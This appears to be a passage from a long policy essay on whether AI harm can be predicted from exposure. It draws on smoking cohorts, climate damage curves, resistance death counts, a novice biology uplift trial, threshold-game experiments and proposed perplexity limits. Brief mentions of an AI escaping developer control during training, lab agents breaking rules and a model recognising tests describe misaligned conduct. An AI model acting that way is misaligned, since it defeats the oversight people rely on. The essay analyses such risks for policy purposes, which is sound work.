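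This works less well if a single unsafe model is enough to cause the whole disaster. Suppose each country loses 4 whether one or both of them train. Holding back is still best when the rival holds back. But if the rival trains, the disaster happens anyway, and a country gets −4 if it also trains or −7 if it holds back, because it loses the lead too. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Inspection is then more useful than penalties, because a country that can see its rival holding back has no reason to train.

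Many people who work on AI risk think *r* is larger. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström likens Amodei's proposals to slowing down to 85, and says the driver needs to stop the car.

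Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his dispute with Häggström is largely about how big *r* is. Governments may disagree about that too. If only one of two governments believes the risk exceeds the prize, the other will train. If one unsafe model is enough to cause a disaster, the first government would then do better to train as well, even though it expects a disaster.

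## Can harm from AI be predicted from exposure?

Two governments that disagree about *r*, the risk that each powerful model imposes on everyone, could settle the matter if somebody measured it. Researchers measured something similar for cigarettes by comparing people who smoked different amounts, and they now know roughly how many years of life a smoker loses.

Exposure is the measurable quantity that is supposed to cause the harm, such as the amount a person smokes. A damage function is a formula or curve that gives the expected harm at each level of exposure. A government can use it to estimate what a limit would achieve before imposing one. Constructing a damage function requires a unit of exposure that does about the same harm wherever it occurs, and observations at enough different levels to show how steeply harm rises. Smoking, climate change and antimicrobial resistance meet these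 requirements to very different degrees.

### Fifty years of British doctors

Smoking has the best damage function of the three. In 1951 Richard Doll and his colleagues asked British doctors how much they smoked, and then recorded for fifty years how the doctors died. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005), in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*, give the lung-cancer results for 34,439 men:

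| Cigarettes a day | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Multiple of the rate for men who never smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 16.9 | 1 |
| 1 to 14 | 130.6 | 8 |
| 15 to 24 | 233.8 | 14 |
| 25 or more | 415.2 | 25 |

*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) also reports what happened to the many doctors who quit. Among men born between 1900 and 1930, those who kept smoking died about ten years younger on average than those who never smoked. Men who quit at about 60, 50, 40 or 30 gained roughly 3, 6, 9 or 10 years of life compared with those who carried on. A doctor can therefore tell a 40-year-old smoker fairly precisely how many years quitting adds on average.

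Even so, estimates of the danger of smoking were far too low for decades. In the 1950s, the death rate of smokers aged 70 to 89 was only 16 per cent above that of non-smokers the same age. By the 1990s it was 183 per cent above. The gap widened partly because non-smokers were living longer, but mainly because most old men in the 1950s had not smoked many cigarettes when young. The old men of the 1990s had, and the army had sold many of them cheap cigarettes when they were conscripts. Cigarettes per day was an incomplete measure of exposure because it left out how long people had smoked. Researchers still greatly underestimated the danger in the 1980s because nobody had yet followed a population of lifelong heavy smokers to the end of their lives.

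The curve holds up well from one country to another. In *Tobacco smoking and all-cause mortality in a large Australian cohort study*, death rates were about double for people smoking around ten cigarettes a day, and four to five times as high for those smoking 25 or more. British and American studies give almost the same overall risks. Smoking deaths can also be estimated where nobody recorded how much people smoked. Lung cancer is so rare among non-smokers that researchers can infer how much a country's people have smoked from its lung-cancer rate, a method that *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* calls crude but reliable over time.

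### Counting deaths from resistance

Antimicrobial resistance has a death toll but no comparable curve relating exposure to harm. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) attributes 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to resistance, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.91 to 1.71 million. This is the number of people who would have lived if drugs had worked against every resistant infection. If the resistant infections had never occurred, 4.95 million people would have lived. The paper gives both figures because nobody knows whether a world without resistance would have fewer infections or just more treatable ones.

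Nobody counted these deaths one by one. The researchers started from the number of people who died of each cause and multiplied by a chain of fractions:

deaths × share involving infection × share from each type of infection × share due to each microbe × share attributable to resistance

The estimate for 2019 drew on 471 million records, but the detailed data for the early steps came from only 16 countries, so statistical models filled the gaps. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, a later study from the same project, revised the 2019 figure to 1.20 million.

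That study also forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050. The researchers worked out what share of past deaths from each group of causes was due to resistance, projected those shares forward with a weighted average of 12 models, and applied them to separate forecasts of deaths from each cause. Fleming Initiative and Google DeepMind's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance* quotes a total of 39 million deaths over 25 years. An influential review begun in 2014 had projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050, about five times the newer forecast for that year.

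These projections extrapolate past trends, so they don't show how many deaths a given cut in antibiotic use would prevent. Exposure is also a poor predictor of where people die. Richer regions use more antibiotics, yet the death rate attributable to resistance in 2019 was highest in western sub-Saharan Africa, at 27.3 per 100,000, and lowest in Australasia, at 6.5. People in poorer regions catch more serious infections and often can't get a second drug when the first one fails. In western sub-Saharan Africa, better access to antibiotics might well reduce deaths from resistance.

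### Two climate curves that part at high temperatures

For climate change, the exposure is tonnes of greenhouse gas. Physics links the tonnes to a rise in temperature, though with a good deal of uncertainty, and an economic damage function then gives the share of world output lost at each temperature. Nordhaus (2017), in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, uses a simple curve in which *T* is warming in degrees Celsius and *D* is the share lost:

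*D* = 0.00236 *T*²

Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, proposed a curve that bends upward much more sharply:

*D* = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*T*/20.46)² + (*T*/6.081)^6.754)

| Warming | Loss on Nordhaus's curve | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 9% |
| 5°C | 5.9% | 25% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

Weitzman chose the exponent 6.754 rather than measuring it. He added a term to an older quadratic curve of Nordhaus's so that the loss would be 50 per cent at 6°C and 99 per cent at 12°C. For the 99 per cent figure, he had in mind a heat-stress study which estimated that warming of 11 to 12°C would leave more than half of today's population living in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would probably be fatal. Weitzman wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially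 for extreme situations.

Nordhaus's curve has no better support at 6°C than Weitzman's. Economists fitted curves like Nordhaus's to estimates for modest warming, where the two curves nearly coincide, so those estimates can't show which is right at higher temperatures. But the choice between them greatly affects policy. Weitzman calculated the chance of losing at least half the world's consumption if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, against 280 before industrialisation. With the same assumptions about warming, the chance was about 0.1 per cent on Nordhaus's quadratic curve and 19 per cent on Weitzman's.

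### Why unlikely outcomes can dominate

Weitzman also doubted how well anyone knew the odds of extreme warming. He assumed that doubling carbon dioxide had a 50 per cent chance of eventually warming the world by 3°C or more, and a 15 per cent chance of 4.5°C or more. Several probability distributions pass through both points and differ mainly in their tails, the regions of unlikely extremes. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the tail is thin, and 12°C is practically impossible. In a fat-tailed distribution the probability falls much more slowly. Weitzman's fat-tailed example implies

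P(*T* ≥ *t*) ≈ 13 × *t*^(−2.97)

so doubling the temperature makes it only about eight times less likely.

Whether the tail matters then depends on how bad the outcomes there are. Economists often assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are. One standard formula sets welfare at −1/*c*, where *c* is the fraction of normal consumption that people still have. Losing half of consumption then costs 1 unit of welfare, and losing 99 per cent costs 99 units. Here is a rough calculation that uses Weitzman's losses and treats 6°C and 12°C as single outcomes:

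| | Chance of 6°C or more | Chance × welfare loss at 6°C | Chance of 12°C or more | Chance × welfare loss at 12°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 1.9% | 0.019 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.00000003 |
| Fat tail | 6.4% | 0.064 | 0.8% | 0.8 |

With the fat tail, the 12°C outcome contributes about twelve times as much expected loss as the 6°C outcome, despite being much less likely. With the thin tail, the 12°C outcome can be ignored. Because nobody can observe which tail is right, Weitzman saw emission cuts mainly as insurance against catastrophe and thought uncertainty about the odds strengthened the case for acting early.

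An energy researcher applied Weitzman's reasoning to AI in the magazine Resources, and the direction of the argument is reasonable. But Weitzman could compare his distributions with 22 published ones for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, so most of the guesswork was in the tail. AI has no similar set of estimates, and even the middle of the distribution rests on opinion. The argument can also count against delay if advanced AI would help prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, because the risks of delay would then have a fat tail too.

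### What would count as exposure to AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it. AI has no comparable unit of exposure. The obvious candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the model's capability, and how much people use it, but each measures something different. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had suggested another measure, how well a model predicts text.

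Computing power is the easiest measure of exposure to count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a developer knows its model's total before release. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. The same amount of computing power can also produce very different dangers, depending on whether it is used to train a model that predicts the weather or one that can break into computers.

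Capability is closer to what people fear, but harm doesn't necessarily rise with it. Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5 in the British institute's exercises, though part of the drop may reflect the newer model being better at recognizing tests. A developer can make a model both more capable and better behaved, whereas smoking more raises the risk of lung cancer.

For everyday harms, the amount of use is a good measure of exposure. Suppose a chatbot answers a million medical questions a day and one answer in ten thousand injures somebody, causing a hundred injuries a day. Doubling the questions would double the injuries if the injury rate stayed the same. A regulator who knew the number of questions and the injury rate would have a workable damage function.

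The three measures can also move in opposite directions. A company that trains a very powerful model and keeps it in-house adds to computing power and capability but not to public use. Another company that puts a small, old model on every phone adds a lot of public use but hardly any capability. Which company has increased the world's exposure to AI depends on the harm being considered.

### Harm before anyone uses the product

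The slow harms from fossil fuels, tobacco and antibiotics come from consumption added up over millions of people. Coal left in the ground doesn't warm the planet, and cigarettes in a warehouse don't give anyone cancer. Some dangers from AI arise during development, before a system has any customers. For example, it could escape its developer's control during training, or a thief could copy it a week before release.

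A virology laboratory is a closer comparison. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham that held the virus. Smallpox had already disappeared outside laboratories, so an estimate based on how many people were catching it would have put the risk near zero. The danger depended on what the laboratory held and how well it was contained.

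Work inside a laboratory could also count as a kind of use. AI companies run large numbers of agents on their own research, and they could record how many hours those agents work and how often they break a rule. If small failures were common, this record would be useful for showing whether they were becoming more common. It would be less useful for predicting a large failure, because an hour of work by next year's model isn't equivalent to an hour of work by this year's. A single failure might also be so severe that there would be no later data to improve the estimate.

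### A trial with 153 novices

The nearest thing to a measured point on a damage curve for AI comes from biology. Many people fear that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Massachusetts that tested part of that fear. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off.

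The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with access (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). People with access did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, especially growing cells, and generally got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

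The trial is also a rare test of whether AI has more effect on people who use it more. Some participants hardly used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with them. Heavier users weren't significantly more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the estimate was imprecise, and struggling participants may have asked for more help.

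So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete them. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

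The result depends heavily on what the novices had to do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. These problems don't test the manual skills that laboratory work requires, such as keeping samples free of contamination. An average of the two results would mean little, because someone trying to make a virus could fail for lack of either kind of skill.

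The trial's results can't be extended to later models either, because it tested only one generation of models and so can't show how novices' success changes as models become more capable. The trial ended in August 2025, and at the faster of METR's growth rates, the length of task that models can manage would have grown about fourteenfold by December 2026. Nobody knows how much of that growth would help a novice in the laboratory. The models in the trial often suggested wrong DNA sequences and wrong chemicals, which later models may have stopped doing. Fixing those errors might raise the success rate sharply if they were what held novices back, but even a much better model might change little if the main obstacle was poor manual skill.

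Researchers could draw a curve by repeating the trial with each new generation of models. This trial was published six months after it ended, so they would need to work faster to keep up. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

### Economic models without a measured curve

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines what to do while the damage function is unknown. It models a new technology that improves faster than the old one and may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal the danger. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back to the old one.

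Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. Suppose people start with a probability μ₀ that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would produce its disaster at a rate of λ a year. After *t* quiet years, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to

μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀)

If μ₀ is 50 per cent and λ is 20 per cent a year, the probability falls to 27 per cent after five quiet years. If λ is 5 per cent a year, it falls only to 44 per cent.

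Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. Society should sometimes even adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because any damage would be larger. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they might cause will adopt too quickly. The argument depends on irreversibility, since otherwise everyone could adopt the technology at once and retreat if something went wrong. Weitzman made the same point about climate change. Waiting to see how bad things get is a poor plan, because roughly 70 per cent of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century after emissions stopped completely.

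The model suits a hospital or a bank deciding whether to rely on AI. It fits frontier development less well, because it treats the danger as a fixed property of one technology. Five years of using weaker AI systems without incident reveal less about a new system that can do things they couldn't. The model also leaves out accidents in the developer's laboratory.

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) assumes that people know the risk exactly. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by *g* = 10 per cent a year but carries a probability δ of human extinction each year. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep what it has gained. It should do so once a year of life is worth *g*/δ times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption today. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because life becomes more valuable relative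 to extra consumption.

How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. For several levels of risk, the table shows how long society should run the AI under Jones's rule and the total chance of extinction it would accept.

| Extinction risk each year (δ) | If γ = 1 | If γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4½ years, 4% |
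| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 1 year, 1% |
| 2% | never start | never start |

With a yearly risk of 1 per cent and γ = 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance that everybody dies in order to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, they would stop using AI once they were a little over 50 per cent richer. Many readers will distrust γ = 1 because of the first result. Jones also finds that people should accept far larger risks if AI lengthens lives, because they would then be weighing lives against lives instead of against consumption.

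Acemoglu and Lensman's model implies starting slowly with AI and then speeding up, while Jones's implies going at full speed and then stopping. They differ because nobody in Jones's simple model learns anything about the risk, so there is no reason to begin cautiously. Each model requires a number that nobody has, though neither requires a curve relating harm to exposure. In Jones's model, raising the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 2 per cent can reduce the time AI should be used from forty years to zero, and no experiment could currently distinguish those two risks.

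### Governments acted on weak climate estimates

It would be unfair to require reliable predictions of harm from exposure for AI when climate policy never had them. Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that economists' models for pricing carbon are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis", partly because their damage functions, which convert warming into economic losses, have no theoretical or empirical foundation. Howard and Sterner, in *Few and not so far between*, combined the published damage estimates and corrected for duplicates and omissions. Putting their preferred damage curve into an earlier version of Nordhaus's model raised the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide three- to fourfold.

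Newer methods have had problems too. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) estimated that warming would make world income 19 per cent lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be. They retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics found that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly affected the results. Their corrected estimate was 17 per cent, with a wider margin of error. Central banks had already used the original paper in their planning.

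Governments acted on climate change and smoking without precise estimates of the harm. Nordhaus estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 would do $31 of damage, but changing only the discount rate moved his figure between about $20 and $128. By then, American officials had already used estimates of this kind in writing regulations with more than $1 trillion in claimed benefits. The Paris Agreement's temperature limits did not come from minimising a damage curve. The Surgeon General's committee reported on smoking in 1964, decades before anyone knew how many years of life a lifelong smoker loses.

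A government doesn't need a damage function before it regulates AI, and an AI company that demands one first is asking for more than tobacco or oil companies ever got. But climate negotiators could disagree about whether 6°C of warming would reduce output by 8 per cent or 50 and still agree to count tonnes of emissions. Cutting emissions helps under either estimate, so countries could set targets and compare their progress without settling the argument about damage. AI negotiators lack an agreed measure like this, because people disagree about which quantity to cut as well as how much harm it does.

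Computing power is the best substitute at present, because officials can count it and there are few very large training runs. It works reasonably well for choosing which models to inspect, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary inspection. It would be a poor measure of the harm itself, as official tar figures were for cigarettes. Companies lowered those figures without making smokers much safer.

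Researchers can count errors and run trials to improve their estimates of harm from using AI. The main difference from smoking is that they must repeat this work as models change. The danger from developing AI is harder to estimate this way because each new model changes the risk. Even if a laboratory has gone years without a serious accident, that record is weak evidence about the safety of its next training run.

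## Jumps, thresholds and points of no return

Someone who knows what 15 and 25 cigarettes a day do to people can make a fair guess about 20. Nobody can make the same kind of guess about the next AI model if the trend might break before it arrives. Trends can break in four ways:

| Break | What happens | Example | Possible in a gradual takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | The best systems suddenly do far more than the trend predicted | The first atomic bombs | Not on a large scale |
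| Change of pace | Improvement continues at a new rate | The faster growth in AI test scores since 2024 | Yes |
| Jump in harm | Damage leaps although its cause grew smoothly | An ice sheet that collapses after slow warming | Yes |
| Point of no return | People can no longer undo a step | The extinction of a species | Yes |

A gradual takeoff rules out, by definition, a jump in capability across most of the distance from human-level to far superhuman AI, but nothing else in the table.

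History gives some reason to expect that AI will avoid such a jump. Most technologies have improved in many small steps, and the atomic bomb is a notable exception. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War carried less than ten tons of explosive, while the Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons. But no earlier technology did part of the research on its own successor, so the historical record is a weaker guide to AI than to most inventions. The record is also not evidence about whether smooth progress can cause sudden damage.

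### Changes of pace

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts one change of pace in April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose by about 90 per cent. A much sharper break has since appeared in pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in an enormous amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, then over *N* tokens

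loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*) / *N*

Perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing at random between two tokens. Lower is better on both measures.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

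There is a fairly mundane explanation for the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, solved the problem, and then applied two years of research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power to draw on. On this account, the fall should slow down when OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

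Broader indexes of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one hypothesis from METR, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

A change of pace can also happen once and stop. A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with steady growth before and after each break. If so, Anthropic may simply have got the speed-up from training models to reason a year after OpenAI did, and the industry hasn't doubled its pace twice. Nobody credited the 2024 break to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough then. This weakens the case for treating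 Anthropic's acceleration as the start of a runaway process, though two breaks of similar size could have different causes.

Whether AI progress could run away depends on a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when computing power stays fixed. He thinks METR's findings at Anthropic make that moderately more likely, but regards them as much stronger evidence that AI will soon do all the research.

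Suppose the first doubling of some capability takes a year, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. The first ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the next ten take less than six months. This takeoff lasts about five years and counts as gradual, but a parliament would experience the end of it as a jump. If each doubling instead took 20 per cent longer than the last, progress would slow. Real growth would also meet limits that this arithmetic ignores, such as a shortage of chips.

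### Slow causes and sudden collapse

Harm can leap even when capability grows at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose an attack on a power company takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI agent that gets each step right with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*^50:

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

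Between the first row and the third, the agent's reliability at each step rises by nine percentage points, and its attacks go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The change would be more gradual for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. But someone who measured only single steps could watch a model improve for years and still be surprised by a sharp rise in successful attacks.

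Climate scientists worry about a similar pattern in ice sheets. As a sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so beyond some point the melting could continue even if the warming stopped. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) cites an estimate that the critical level of carbon dioxide for the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million. The level in 2024 was 425, already inside that range, and nobody knows how much further it can rise before reaching the critical level.

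Societies may have such thresholds too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms build up to it, as fabricated news weakens trust, cyberattacks weaken infrastructure, and automation weakens the economy. Each harm makes the others harder to deal with, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed sets off failures that spread between systems.

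This differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people can lose their influence without any sudden collapse. It also gives researchers who study bias and misinformation a reason to work with those who worry about extinction, since on Kasirzadeh's account both groups may be studying the same catastrophe at different stages.

But the hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh lists what an estimate of the critical threshold would require, including historical trends, expert opinion and continual monitoring, but doesn't make one. Societies also repair themselves. Banks that survive a fraud tighten their checks, and hospitals that lose their records to hackers start keeping backups. To reach the threshold, small harms therefore have to build up faster than people fix them, and a longer takeoff gives more time for both the harms and the repairs.

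### A game with a hidden threshold

If a group knows that a dangerous threshold exists but not where it is, self-interest may no longer keep its members from crossing it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this by having 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game, without telling them that it was about climate change.

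The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, which represented cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips in total, every member lost a large sum, but a separate fund of €20 each kept anyone from ending up in debt. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would each buy, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

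Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In versions where the loss or the threshold was uncertain, the students knew only its range, and the spin of a wheel determined the value after everyone had made their purchases.

| Version | Loss per student | Chips needed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
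| Loss uncertain | €10 to €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but all 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold failed to avoid the loss. Only four of them bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding it. The best chance among those four was one in five, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

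The explanation lies in what one more chip is worth to the student who buys it. With a known threshold of 150, each student can buy 15. Someone who stops at the ten cheap chips saves €5, but the group then falls short and that student loses €15 along with everyone else. With the threshold equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one in a hundred. Its value to the buyer is

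€15/100 + €0.05 = €0.20

The chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group, shared equally among its ten members. The group would be better off if a student bought it, but no student gains by doing so.

Leaving aside the €20 fund, each student would end up with €10 if everyone bought all 20 chips, and would be €4 in debt if nobody bought any. But a student who expected the other nine to buy all their chips would do €8 better by buying only the cheap ones. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't create this problem, because the average loss is still €15 and falling one chip short still triggers all of it.

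Students who faced an uncertain threshold also proposed higher targets than the other groups but bought fewer chips. Their proposed targets averaged about 166 chips, and they bought roughly half that many. Where only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent when everything was known. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries agreed to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged cuts that were too small to do it. The resemblance is suggestive, but countries also had expensive coal plants to replace and faced pressure from oil companies, which could explain the shortfall even without an uncertain threshold.

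### How precise a warning has to be

Better science could narrow the range. A €1 chip is worth buying if it returns at least €1 to the buyer, so for a range *w* chips wide, the condition for cooperation is

€15/*w* + €0.05 ≥ €1, which means *w* ≤ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

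| Chips needed | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, some groups were certain to avoid crossing it, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance. When the range was 140 to 160, every group crossed it. Scientists who narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have removed four-fifths of the uncertainty without stopping the groups from crossing the threshold.

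Both experiments gave each group only one round of buying, while governments meet repeatedly and may learn more over time. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

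| What the group knew | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly made people pay more in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, although it required just $22 from each player. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a late warning can prompt action but may not be enough on its own.

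Unlike the students in these games, governments differ in wealth, answer to voters and can punish one another. The games resemble AI more than climate change in one respect, because a group of six or ten is closer to the number of frontier developers than to the number of countries. But a student who bought few chips kept only a few euros, while a developer that ignores a limit may gain a lead over its rivals. The students also knew the exact range and the odds, which people deciding about AI don't, so the games probably make cooperation on AI look easier than it is.

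An uncertain threshold is still better than none, since groups in an earlier experiment cited by Hurlstone and colleagues contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced no threshold. In the Magdeburg game, the extra effort gave no protection against the large loss because 77 chips could never be enough. Half-measures may do better in AI, where a company that improves its security halfway will at least stop the less skilled thieves.

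### OpenAI's limit without a number

AI may have several dangerous thresholds, such as when a system can build its successor without human help or when people can no longer follow what it is doing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by their perplexity and agree on shared safety limits defined partly by that measure. Developers would stay within those limits until they could better understand and monitor their models.

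Eight days later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal about how far AI may exceed people. Developers would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for violations.

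Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity has remained a useful measure while many other tests have become obsolete. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. As loss fell, the models learned to hold a fluent conversation, then to do expert-level cybersecurity work, and most recently to solve open problems in mathematics.

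But as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out when OpenAI published the figures, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on that scale. Someone who proposed a limit of 0.75 today would be guessing what a model with that loss could do. So perplexity may measure progress quite well without showing where the danger begins.

Agreeing on a number wouldn't be enough to turn the game with a hidden threshold into the easier game with a known one. Students cooperated at 150 chips because falling short was certain to cost them €15. If developers agreed on a limit of 0.75 and one of them trained a model to 0.74, nothing would necessarily go wrong, and the company might gain customers. Barrett and Dannenberg make a related point about climate talks, where negotiators wanted science rather than politics to set the threshold because only a scientific one would be credible.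 A limit that developers choose for themselves needs inspectors and penalties, because a developer that crosses it doesn't automatically lose anything.

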